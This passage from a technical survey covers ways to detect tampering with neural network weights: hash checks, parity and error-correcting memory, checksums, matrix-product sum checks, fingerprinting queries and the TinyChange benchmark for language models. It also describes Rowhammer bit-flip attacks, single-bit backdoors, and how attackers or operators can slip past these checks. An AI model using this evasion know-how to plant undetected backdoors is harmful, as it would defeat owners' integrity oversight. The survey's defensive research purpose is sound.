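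*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed hashing every layer after each inference and holding back the answer until the hashes match. The table shows how long this took on a GPU for three image classifiers with 8-bit weights, processing one image at a time.

| Classifier | Inference | SHA-256 check | xxHash check | xxHash check with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.1 ms | 28.7 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
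| MobileNetV2 | 19.5 ms | 74.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.0 ms | 164.2 ms | 22.1 ms | 0.37 ms |

Checking VGG-11 with SHA-256 took nearly eight times as long as running it, which the paper describes as a slowdown of up to 7 times. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, but a hash function has to process blocks of data in order, so the check can't finish until the largest layer has been hashed.

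ModelShield therefore uses xxHash, a fast hash function that is not cryptographically secure. It also splits each layer into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel, and then hashes the results. For a layer of n blocks in c chunks, the time is proportional to (n/c − 1) + (c − 1), which is smallest when c = √n. A layer of 10,000 blocks then takes 198 steps instead of 9,999. The added time falls to at most 1.8%.

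ModelShield has no secret key and keeps its hashes in the same memory as the weights, so an attacker could try to alter both. Guo and colleagues argue that this is almost impossible because all the cells in a memory row flip in the same direction, which limits how a stored hash can be changed. They estimate the attacker's chance at 1 in 2¹²⁷ for SHA-256. For the 64-bit xxHash, the chance that one hash can be turned into another by flips in a single direction is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 100 million, and an attacker could search offline for weight changes that produce such a hash.

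But such an attacker would still have to flip about 21 particular bits in the stored hash. Even in the most vulnerable memory that *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated, Rowhammer could flip only about 65 bits in a million. ModelShield therefore gets more protection from the scarcity of flippable bits than from the direction in which they can flip.

Checking a large language model also uses a lot of memory bandwidth. To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to read nearly all the weights. For a 16-gigabyte model on an H100, this takes about 5 milliseconds, and reading all the weights again for a separate check would roughly double the time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU, which avoids sending the weights to another processor but still requires a second read. An operator can reduce the added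 time per token by serving many users in one batch, checking less often, or checking the weights as they arrive for the main computation.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a checksum for stored intermediate results, which the main processor verifies just before the GPU reads them. A bit flip in the short time between the check and the read goes undetected.

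### Parity and error-correcting memory

The simplest check is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. For example, the 8-bit weights 12, 5, 7 and −20 are stored as 00001100, 00000101, 00000111 and 11101100. Together they contain twelve 1s, so their parity bit is 0.

Flipping the top bit of the first weight turns 12 into −116 and makes the number of 1s odd, so the check raises an alarm. If the top bit of the second weight also flips, 5 becomes −123 and the number of 1s is even again, so the check passes even though the weights are now further from their approved values.

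A parity bit detects flips in its group only when their number is odd. Using more groups makes random flips less likely to go undetected. With 16 large groups, the check always detects one or three flips, but it misses two random flips 6.25% of the time and four about 1.1% of the time. An attacker who knows the groups can always avoid detection by putting two flips in the same group.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64-bit word. It can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two, because any two valid words differ in at least four places. In a smaller code with 8-bit words, 00000000 and 11110000 could both be valid. If the memory holds 00000000, the outcome depends on how many bits flip:

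- One flip gives 10000000. The original is the closest valid word, so the memory restores it.
- Two flips give 11000000, which is equally far from both words. The memory reports an error that it can't correct.
- Three flips give 11100000, which is closer to 11110000. The memory "corrects" the word to 11110000, so the program receives four wrong bits.
- Four flips give 11110000, a valid word, and the memory detects nothing.

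Whether ECC can repair bit flips depends less on their total number than on how many share a word. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters fills 2 billion 64-bit words, so if 1,000 bits flip at random, the chance that any two share a word is about 1 in 4,000. ECC would nearly always repair all 1,000, but three flips in one word can go undetected.

In *SAVE*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that attackers have developed Rowhammer methods that get past ECC. They report that ECC uses 10% to 20% more memory and reduces speed by 2% to 3%, and that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack it.

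### Two bits for each group of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed a checksum to detect one attack, which uses gradients to find the most damaging bits in a classifier with 8-bit weights. They simulated 100 attacks of ten bit flips on each of two classifiers. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 were in a weight's top bit. Flipping this bit always changes the weight by 128.

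RADAR adds up the weights in a group to get a sum M. It then divides M by 128 and by 256, rounds each result down, and stores one bit for each to record whether it is even or odd. Adding 128 to M or subtracting it always changes the first stored bit, and doing the same with 256 always changes the second. Flips of the weights' top bits can go undetected only if their net change to M is zero or a multiple of 512.

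The table applies both checks to the group 12, 5, 7 and −20, for which M is 4.

| Weights whose top bit flips | Flips | New value of M | Parity bit | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −124 | detects | detects |
| 12 and 5 | 2 | −252 | misses | detects |
| 12 and −20 | 2 | 4 | misses | misses |
| 12, 5 and 7 | 3 | −380 | detects | detects |
| all four | 4 | −252 | misses | detects |

RADAR misses the flips in 12 and −20 because the first weight falls by 128 and the second rises by 128. To make such pairs harder to find, RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. If the key subtracts −20 and adds the others, M starts at 44 and the same two flips reduce it to −212, so the check detects them. The key can also make flips in other pairs cancel, such as 12 and 5 if it subtracts only one of them. About half the pairs in a group still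 go undetected, but the attacker doesn't know which.

Interleaving spreads each group of weights across a layer. For example, one group might contain weights 0, 8, 16 and so on, so flips that are close together fall in different groups. An attacker who doesn't know the spacing can't easily place two flips in the same group. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who made ten extra flips to cancel the original ten. Detection fell sharply without interleaving but stayed close to its usual level with it.

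RADAR detected about 95% of the bit flips in ResNet-18. It is much less likely to miss a whole attack than a single flip, because one suspicious group is enough to raise an alarm. In a million trials, each with ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights divided into groups of 32, the check missed all ten flips about once per 100,000 trials. This happens only when no group shows a change, usually because the flips cancel in pairs.

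Unlike with a cryptographic hash, RADAR's chance of detecting a change also depends on how far the weight moves. Flipping the second-highest bit shifts M by 64, which changes the first stored bit only about half the time. Flipping the lowest bit shifts M by 1 and goes undetected more than 99% of the time. Storing a third bit lets RADAR detect flips of the second-highest bit. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could flip only second-highest bits would need about 30 flips in ResNet-20 to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips.

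### Checking only the most vulnerable layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, reduce a whole layer to an 8-bit hash. Their method uses a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. At each step, it combines the current hash h with the next weight x and looks up the result:

new h = T(h ⊕ x),

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

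If one 8-bit weight changes, the running hash h changes at that step. Every later step turns different values of h into different results, so the final hash must differ too. If two weights change, the second can cancel the effect of the first, but only one of its 256 possible values does so. The chance of detection is therefore 100% for one changed weight and about 99.6% for two or more. In a 16-bit model, a change to one weight could go undetected if both its bytes changed, but a single flipped bit would always be detected.

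The owner keeps the order of the weights secret because an attacker who knew both the order and the table could calculate a second change that would restore the hash.

HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers with the highest vulnerability scores. It scores each weight by (w × ∂L/∂w)², where L is the loss, a measure of the network's error. This score estimates how much reversing the weight's sign would affect the loss. A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores.

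In 50 attacks on each of six classifiers, hashing a few layers was enough to detect every attack. VGG-11 and AlexNet needed one hashed layer, while MobileNetV2 needed five of its 53. With three layers hashed, the detection rate for MobileNetV2 was 96.2%.

The check doesn't detect bit flips in layers it doesn't cover. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers are covered, but their experiments used the standard attack, which doesn't try to avoid them. The 100% detection rate therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who tries to avoid those layers.

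Protecting only certain bits has a similar drawback. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025) proposes extra protection for exponent bits in language models. This covers many of the most damaging random flips, but it doesn't cover sign bits. Galil and colleagues ruined a model with about 30 billion parameters by flipping two sign bits.

The detection rates for RADAR and HASHTAG are now mainly of historical interest, because both teams tested small image classifiers against a 2019 attack that needed several bit flips. Newer attacks can ruin a language model or plant a backdoor with a single flip. HASHTAG is still guaranteed to detect a single changed weight, but only in the layers it hashes.

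### Newer checks

BitShield protects neural networks compiled into standalone programs. In these programs, an attacker can flip bits in the instructions as well as in the weights. A single flipped instruction bit can make a function return before it reaches a checksum comparison. In 13 compiled classifiers, an average of 2.9% of instruction bits could each reduce accuracy to the level of guessing if flipped.

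BitShield monitors the network's calculations instead of comparing its weights with a stored summary:

1. It measures how far the output probabilities are from a uniform guess.
2. It calculates how this distance would change with each weight in the last layer, and adds up the sizes of these gradients.
3. It raises an alarm if the total falls outside the range seen on the training data, plus a margin.

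BitShield protects its check by using a checksum of the program's instructions to decode numbers that the gradient calculation needs. Altered instructions produce the wrong checksum, which disrupts the calculation and usually triggers an alarm.

In simulations with BitShield, every attack on the instructions and 92.5% of attacks on the weights failed, but these figures include attacks that failed for reasons other than detection. Of 5,000 attempts on the instructions, 2,346 found no usable bits, 143 did too little damage to count, and the check detected the other 2,511. Attackers who could avoid up to 90% of the bits that most influenced the check succeeded 15.3% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if it reduced accuracy by at least 3%, so the tests don't measure how well BitShield detects less damaging changes.

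BitShield can also raise false alarms, because it checks whether a calculation looks normal. With its default margin, it raised none on ordinary test images for two classifiers, but it flagged 1.32% of images from other datasets for one of the classifiers. ModelShield, RADAR and HASHTAG avoid this problem because their summaries of unchanged weights are always the same.

SAVE compares every weight with a clean copy in the main processor's memory. After the GPU finishes a layer, it sends the layer's weights back for comparison while it computes the next one. As long as the clean copy is intact, this detects any number of changed weights, except for bits that flip back before the comparison. It requires enough main memory for a second copy of the model and about 20% more work from the main processor. For intermediate results, but not for weights, SAVE ignores bits that would change a value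 by less than 0.00001.

This approach would be slow for a large language model that produces one token at a time. Sending 16 gigabytes of weights over a typical fast connection between the GPU and the main processor takes about a quarter of a second, 50 times as long as the 5 milliseconds the GPU needs to read them. Zheng and colleagues tested smaller vision and robotics models and left language models for future work.

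*LM-Fix* (2025), designed for language models, runs a short test input through the model and uses hashes to check the results. It detects up to 99% of single bit flips and nearly 100% of cases with more than two. Several flips rarely cancel each other's effects on the results, as they can in a parity group.

The table compares the main results. In every test except SAVE's, which used random flips, and LM-Fix's, the attacker chose which bits to flip.

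| Design | What it checks | Flips tested | Result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | all weights | up to 300 | no loss of accuracy | up to 1.8% |
| RADAR | all weights, mainly top bits | 10 | about 9.5 flips detected in ResNet-18 | 1.8% to 5.3% |
| HASHTAG | 1 to 5 layers | 3 to 90 on average | 100% of attacks detected | under 1% |
| BitShield | last-layer gradients and instructions | varied | 92.5% of weight attacks stopped | 2.5% on average |
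| SAVE | all weights and some intermediate results | up to about 4,000 | almost no loss of accuracy | about 8% on average |
| LM-Fix | results for a test input | 1, and more than 2 | up to 99%, and nearly 100% | about 1% to 7.7% |

*SILK* (2026) builds the check into the chip that runs the model. It stores check values in the lowest bits of the quantised weights, verifies the weights as they arrive, and holds back the results until the check is complete. Reading all the weights of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters took 0.41% longer with the check, compared with 1.95% longer for a more conventional design. Because the chip checks the same data it then uses, a bit flip in memory cannot change the weights between the check and their use.

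### Sum checks on matrix products

Algorithm-based fault tolerance checks a network's matrix multiplications. Suppose a layer multiplies the weight matrix W, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the input (5, 6). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums of W are 4 and 6, and multiplying each by its input and adding the results gives the same total, 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If the multiplication goes wrong, the two totals will usually differ.

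This check also detects a changed weight, but only if the program calculated the column sums before the change. If the weight 1 becomes 9, the outputs add up to 96. Column sums calculated from the altered weights are 12 and 6, which also give 96, so the check passes. Column sums saved from the approved model still give 56, so the check detects the change.

Even saved sums can miss a pair of changes. If the 3 also becomes −5, the first column again adds up to 4 and the outputs again total 56. These two changes cancel for every input. A second saved sum that counts the second row twice would detect them.

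In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that the weights arrive from memory intact and test only errors in the multiplication, so their results don't show how well the method detects changed parameters. ReaLM also ignores errors too small or too rare to do much harm, with limits set to allow a 0.3 rise in perplexity or a 0.5% loss of accuracy. In one test, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29. It adds 1.42% to the circuit's area and 1.79% to its power use.

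Huang and colleagues sum the inputs instead and multiply the result by the weights. A weight that changed before the multiplication affects both totals equally, so this version can't detect it either. They check only layers whose output is no wider than their input, to reduce the extra work.

ReaLM multiplies integers, so its sums are exact. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the totals differ even when nothing is wrong, so the check must ignore differences below a threshold. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and 4,096 outputs between 1 and 2, and rounds the outputs to BF16. The rounding errors typically shift the total of the outputs by about 0.14. Flipping the last fraction bit of a weight of 0.0234 changes the total by only 0.00012, and flipping its sign bit changes the total by 0.047. Rounding would hide both changes, but flipping the top exponent bit would be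 obvious.

About 1.4 million weights would each have to change by 0.00012, in random directions, to shift the total as much as the rounding typically does. Calculating the total before rounding the outputs to BF16 would make the check more sensitive.

Setting the threshold is difficult in low-precision formats. The standard formula multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's relative rounding error. It is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) gives a result of about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16, which is too large for the formula to provide a usable threshold. The paper also cites an earlier test in which a BF16 sum check raised false alarms on machines that had passed production tests.

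*V-ABFT* (2026) sets the error threshold from the variance of the numbers. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration. It detected every flip in the four highest exponent bits and over 99% in the next one. It detected fewer flips in lower bits, and these were harder to detect in larger matrices. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) can identify which entry of a half-precision product is wrong, but its guarantee covers only errors larger than the rounding bound.

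## Tests of specially chosen queries on image classifiers

An owner who can only send images to a classifier and read its labels has to check for changes by comparing those labels with the reference model's. A small change to the weights rarely alters the label of an ordinary photograph, so researchers have looked for images whose labels change more easily. In the largest comparison so far, the best of these images cut the number of queries from about 41 to about 5. But the experiments mostly altered entire layers or networks, and none measured the effect of changing a single weight.

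The number of queries depends on p, the probability that a change alters the label of a given test image. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, calculate the chance that at least one of s labels differs as 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. This is the formula for finding a changed weight by reading weights at random, with p in place of k/N. To reach a chance c of detection, the owner needs

s = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

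queries, rounded up. For a 95% chance, that is five queries if p is 50% and 299 if p is 1%.

### Images with a large gradient

He and colleagues choose images by calculating how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. A small weight change Δw moves each output by roughly the output's gradient (its list of slopes, one per weight) multiplied by Δw. The owner doesn't know Δw, so the method looks for images where the slopes are large overall. It maximises

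S = ‖∂f/∂W‖²,

which is the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every weight in W. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from an ordinary image and calculate S on the reference model.
2. Adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises S.
3. Bring any pixel outside the valid range of 0 to 255 back into it.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the image drifts too far from the original.
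5. Store the final image with the reference model's answer.

He et al. call the results *sensitive samples*. The researchers include only the last layer's weights in W because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer.

For a last layer with two classes, S is 4(p₁p₂)²‖h‖², where p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities and ‖h‖ is the length of the layer's input vector. S is 0.25‖h‖² when the classes are equally likely, but only about 0.0004‖h‖², roughly 640 times smaller, when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Maximising S therefore favours images that activate the network strongly and give the two classes similar probabilities.

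When S is large, a random change to all the weights is expected to move the outputs a lot. But the effect of changing one weight depends only on the slopes for that weight, which are zero if the unit feeding it is inactive, even when S is large. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 sensitive samples and pick a few that together activate as many units as possible, each time adding the image that activates the most new units. In one face classifier, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 units, so changing a weight that leads out of any of the other 800 would not have changed the ten answers.

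The table gives the share of trials in which at least one label changed.

| Change | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face classifier | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Retraining a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Rounding a classifier's weights from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% |

Two ordinary images detected the stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. Choosing images that complement each other also improved detection. In the experiment, two such images exposed the rounded weights 84.7% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if each had an independent 50.3% chance of doing so.

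The test is much easier when a service returns more than one label. With the top three labels in order, a single image was enough to detect the rounded weights every time. Adding the top label's probability, given to two decimal places, didn't help because most rounded to 100%.

The 2019 conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, reports detection rates above 99.95% and guarantees no false alarms. The guarantee assumes that an unchanged classifier always gives the same image the same label, as Le Merrer and Trédan also assume. But rounding differences between chips could change the label of an image near the boundary between two classes. An owner would need to run the test images on an unaltered copy under the service's normal conditions and discard any whose labels change.

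### From 0.1% of the weights to 80%

Only one of these early experiments directly varied the number of changed weights. In that experiment, He and colleagues trained a single-layer network to recognise 40 people from the AT&T collection of face photographs. They used a single layer so that the weights would matter about equally. They then picked between 0.1% and 80% of the weights at random and added noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to each.

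Detection rose with both the share of weights changed and the number of sensitive samples. It exceeded 95% when 1% of the weights changed.

Even changing 0.1% of the weights means changing far more than one. The AT&T photographs measure 92 by 112 pixels, so a network that took them at full size would have 412,160 weights, and 0.1% of these is 412. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.1% is 8 million. The changes were also large in distance, since noise of this size on 412 weights moves the parameters by about 20 in total.

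The result can't simply be scaled down to one weight, because each weight in this network affects only one person's logit, like the last-layer weights of Llama 3.1 8B discussed earlier. If a test image leaves two people's logits nearly tied for highest, small changes to the weights for the other 38 people can't alter the label, and about half of the changes to the remaining weights widen the gap between the top two logits. The image would therefore reveal at most about one in 40 small single-weight changes. When 412 weights change at random, about ten of the changes affect each person's logit, so both leading logits almost certainly move and the label changes about half the time.

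### Images near a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the images whose top labels tie, like the border inputs of language models. Changing the weights usually moves the boundary, which may leave a nearby image on the other side.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested three ways of finding such images:

- **Small adversarial changes.** They adjusted test images in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, using the smallest step that produced enough misclassified images.
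- **Perturbed weights.** They added a little random noise to every weight in a copy of the model and kept the test images whose labels changed.
- **Random pixels.** They set each pixel to black or white at random. Training puts little constraint on the labels of such images, so a weight change can easily alter them.

They compared sets of 100 images on three networks that read handwritten digits. Compression, fine-tuning and similar changes altered fewer than 2% of the labels on ordinary test images. The adversarial images did best on average, with up to 86% of their labels changing. Random pixels also worked surprisingly well. A backdoor altered 45.6% of the labels on these images and 5.2% on ordinary ones, so detecting it with 95% probability would take five queries instead of 56.

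The tests missed some changes in the same experiments. Le Merrer and Trédan set one network's smallest weights to zero, raising the cut-off in steps of 0.001. At a cut-off of 0.003, accuracy on 10,000 test images was still 98.49% and no query they tried revealed the change, though it probably affected thousands of the network's 669,706 parameters. At 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, so the labels of at least two test images must have changed, but their 100 chosen images did not reveal the change. In five much larger classifiers, with 4 to 144 million parameters, setting weights to zero with a cut-off of 0.00001 also went undetected.

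*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) finds images near the boundary without using the classifier's weights. It varies a photograph using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. It adjusts the code until the classifier's label changes, and keeps images near that point. An independent server stores these images with their expected labels, so customers can run the check themselves. In the experiments, about seven images were enough to detect every altered model, and generating test images took one second instead of 300.

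Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, object to building the test from queries alone. If someone has already altered the classifier, the altered version's answers become the reference and later checks will pass. The owner normally has the weights, so avoiding them gains little.

An image just on the "cat" side of the boundary between cats and dogs changes label only if the boundary moves in one direction. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) uses pairs of images, one on each side of the boundary, so a shift in either direction can change one of the labels.

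Another solution is to use queries that tie more classes. Suppose k classes are tied and a weight change shifts their logits at random without favouring any class. The original label stays on top with probability 1/k, so it changes with probability 1 − 1/k. That is 50% for two classes, 67% for three and 90% for ten.

Bai, He and colleagues use this kind of image in their method, IBSF, but justify it differently. They define an image's sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy between the output probabilities before and after the parameters change. They assume that changes are equally likely to push the probabilities in any direction, so the average shift in the probabilities is zero. The sensitivity then reduces to the entropy of the original probabilities, −Σyᵢ log yᵢ, which is log k for a k-way tie and so increases with k.

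This proof doesn't establish much about detecting changes, because the entropy is the same however far the weights move, even if they don't move at all. The 1 − 1/k argument gives a better reason to expect ties among many classes to reveal changes, though real changes may favour some classes over others.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for places where the boundary is steep, meaning that the outputs respond strongly to a change. It does this by making the leading logits as equal and as large as possible. Large logits help because they usually come from strong activations, and doubling the activations that enter the last layer doubles the effect of changing any of its weights.

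### Five methods on 270 altered models

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared sensitive samples, PublicCheck, IBSF, SDBF and MiSentry. MiSentry searches for images on which a collection of altered models disagrees with the original.

The researchers trained three types of classifier on each of three image collections and made 30 altered versions of each of the nine models. The alterations were fine-tuning the last layer, retraining to misclassify one chosen image, planting a backdoor, flipping up to five bits, quantising the weights to between 4 and 8 bits, and pruning 5% to 40% of the weights. For each of the nine models, they tested 500 images from each method and 500 ordinary images on all 30 altered versions, which gives 135,000 comparisons per method.

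The table gives the share of labels that changed and the number of queries needed, at that rate, for a 95% chance of at least one disagreement.

| Images | Labels changed, all alterations | Queries | Labels changed, bit flips | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 5 | 48.0% | 5 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 5 | 47.2% | 5 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 9 | 25.7% | 11 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 13 | 10.0% | 29 |
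| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 22 | 0.03% | about 10,000 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 41 | 2.3% | 128 |

The query counts are too low because they assume that all alterations are equally easy to detect. Quantisation changed the labels of 21% of ordinary images, while last-layer fine-tuning changed only 0.24%. If each type of alteration is given its own rate, testing with 41 ordinary images would detect about 66% of the altered models, and testing with five SDBF images would detect about 88%. Differences within each type would lower both figures further. For last-layer fine-tuning alone, a 95% chance of detection requires 13 SDBF images or about 1,250 ordinary ones.

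The bit-flip results come closest to testing a change to one parameter. Hoque and colleagues chose flips that altered as few labels as possible on a sample of images, which makes them harder to detect than flips chosen to ruin the model. But they flipped bits in versions of the models with 8-bit weights. If the reference labels came from the original models, some of the disagreements may be due to rounding all the weights to 8 bits. Rounding would be particularly likely to change the labels of images that were nearly tied between two labels. The results also don't separate one flip from five.

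The backdoors in this comparison are easier to find than those planted by flipping a single bit. Hoque and colleagues retrained the whole network to plant each one, allowed accuracy to fall by up to three percentage points, and changed the labels of 6.4% of ordinary images. The one-bit backdoors described earlier reduced accuracy by an average of 0.06 points. SDBF's 79% rate on the retrained backdoors therefore may not carry over to one-bit backdoors.

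PublicCheck's images changed label 49.8% of the time for backdoors and 51.7% for quantisation, close to the expected limit of 50% for two-way ties. SDBF, which is designed to produce ties among ten classes, reached 79.4% and 66.4%.

Sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images on four of the six types of alteration, in contrast with the original results. The difference may arise because Hoque and colleagues' adaptation of the released code maximises the slopes of log probabilities instead of probabilities. The log probabilities of unlikely classes can respond strongly to the weights even when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, so this search pushes images less strongly towards a tie between classes. The owner would then see the same label even though the hidden scores had changed.

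### Why sensitive queries differ from ordinary ones

Hoque and colleagues also prove that test images can't be much more sensitive than ordinary images without being statistically different from them. Suppose the alterations follow some probability distribution T. An image's sensitivity is the probability that an alteration drawn from T changes its label. Let Δ be the average sensitivity of the test images minus that of ordinary images. Then

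TV ≥ |Δ| and BA ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of test images and ordinary images. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. BA is the balanced accuracy of the best possible method for telling the two kinds of image apart. It averages the share of test images and the share of ordinary images that the method identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

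The proof takes two steps:

1. Take any function that gives each image a number between 0 and 1. The function's averages over the two collections can differ by at most TV. Sensitivity is a probability, so it is such a function, and the difference between its averages is Δ. Therefore TV is at least |Δ|.
2. A standard result in statistics gives the best balanced accuracy as (1 + TV)/2. Replacing TV with the smaller number |Δ| gives the second bound.

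For SDBF, the average gap is 42.3 percentage points, so the best method must score at least 71.1%. For sensitive samples, the gap is 5.9 points, so the minimum score is only 52.9%. These are minimum values, and test images can differ from ordinary ones in many ways unrelated to sensitivity.

An operator who recognises the test queries can defeat the check. In most of the cases Hoque and colleagues examined, this reversed the advantage of specially chosen images, so that testing with ordinary images took fewer queries.

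Hoque and colleagues limit their findings to the five methods, the classifiers and image collections they used, and the alterations they tried or close variants of these. They don't conclude that every query-based test is insecure. The outcome depends on how well the operator recognises the queries. In the least successful case, PublicCheck needed 66 queries for a 95% chance of ten disagreements, compared with 221 for ordinary images. Sensitivity doesn't fully explain the problem. Sensitive samples had the smallest gap of the five methods but were among the easiest to recognise, probably because the method leaves traces when it generates them.

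Making test images more like ordinary ones reduces their sensitivity to changed parameters. Hoque and colleagues designed a method, MAZE, to produce such images, and they were harder to recognise as tests. But when MAZE succeeded in modifying an image, the label changed only 7.19% of the time, barely above the 7.10% for ordinary images. The theorem implies this trade-off, since images with exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones must have the same average sensitivity.

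The trade-off matters only when the operator might answer test queries differently from other requests. A memory fault, or an outside attacker who changes the weights but doesn't control the service, affects both kinds of request in the same way. In those cases, an owner can use the most sensitive images available, even if they don't look ordinary.

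## Tests on language models with changes of graded size

Researchers have altered language models by increasing amounts and recorded the smallest change each detector could find. The most sensitive detector with a published threshold found the removal of one weight in 1,024, or about 7.8 million weights in a model with 8 billion. No experiment tested a change to just one weight.

### Why an unchanged model's log probabilities vary

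An unchanged model's log probabilities depend on how many requests the server processes in the same batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a GPU adds up a long list of numbers in blocks, and that the batch size can affect how it splits the list. A different split changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that varying load is the main cause of the variation. A popular explanation is that the GPU's parallel processors can finish their work in any order, but the analysis found that this rarely matters when a language model runs. Hardware and software add to the variation. Chauvin and colleagues note that successive requests to a commercial service are likely to reach different GPUs.

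*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied with batch size. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.08 points in FP16. This difference is consistent with FP16's three extra fraction bits, which make its rounding errors about eight times smaller. Much of the noise doesn't affect the generated text, because the top token changes only if the noise exceeds that token's lead over the second most likely one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore measures variation in the probabilities.

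In the earlier two-token example, changing one weight shifted each token's probability by 0.25 percentage points, about as much as the noise in BF16. Averaging several answers reduces this noise. If the noise is 0.3 points and independent between answers, a tester who sees the probabilities can detect the shift with about 18 answers from each model, while a tester who sees only text would need about 495,000.

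Batch-invariant computation gives a request the same output whatever other requests are in the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Engineers achieve this by replacing operations such as matrix multiplication and attention with versions that always add numbers in the same order. In a Thinking Machines Lab test summarised by Zhu (2025) in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with ordinary software and one with the batch-invariant version.

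Different chips or software versions can still round differently. But if a service used batch-invariant software and never changed its hardware or programs, its noise floor would be zero, and any difference in a log probability would show that something had changed.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange to measure how detection depends on the size of a change. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, with the size of each kind of change increasing in powers of two. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their follow-up study, which introduced the detector B3IT, used nine models and extended the ranges.

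| Change | Original study | B3IT study |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Pruning | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 1/1,048,576 of the weights to all of them |
| Random noise on every weight (standard deviation) | 0.00003 to 1 | 0.000000001 to 1 |

Each fine-tuning step trains the model on one real conversation between a user and GPT-4. The models already write similarly to GPT-4, so this training changes them only slightly, which makes the test harder. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, is also low, at 0.000001.

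Only pruning directly sets the number of changed weights, k. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest fraction pruned in the original study is about 7.8 million weights, and the smallest in the B3IT study is about 7,600.

TinyChange prunes either random weights or the smallest ones, and the two methods move the parameters by very different distances. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, setting a random 7.8 million of them to zero moves the parameters a Euclidean distance of about 56. Setting the smallest 7.8 million to zero moves them only about 0.04, slightly less than flipping the sign of a single weight of 0.0234.

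With random noise, k is smaller than it appears. The original study stored its altered models in BF16, where rounding erases small changes to large weights. With the same bell curve, noise of 0.00003 would change only about a third of the weights. If the B3IT study also used BF16, its weakest noise would change roughly 90,000 of the 8 billion weights, with nearly all of the changed ones very close to zero.

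### Two tests that read the answers

The simplest of the four detectors compares scores on a benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues used 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU and drew ten answers to each question from both models, at a temperature of 0.1. The test takes the absolute difference between the two models' shares of correct answers on each question, then averages these differences over all the questions. If a change makes one question easier and another harder, the total score may stay the same, but the average difference still rises.

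*Model Equality Testing* compares the text of the answers without marking them right or wrong. In the TinyChange experiments, the test worked as follows:

1. Send 25 prompts to both models at temperature 1, and collect ten answers of 50 tokens to each prompt from each model.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match.
3. Calculate the average similarity between answers from the reference model, between answers from the other model, and between answers from different models.
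4. Add the two within-model averages and subtract twice the between-model average.

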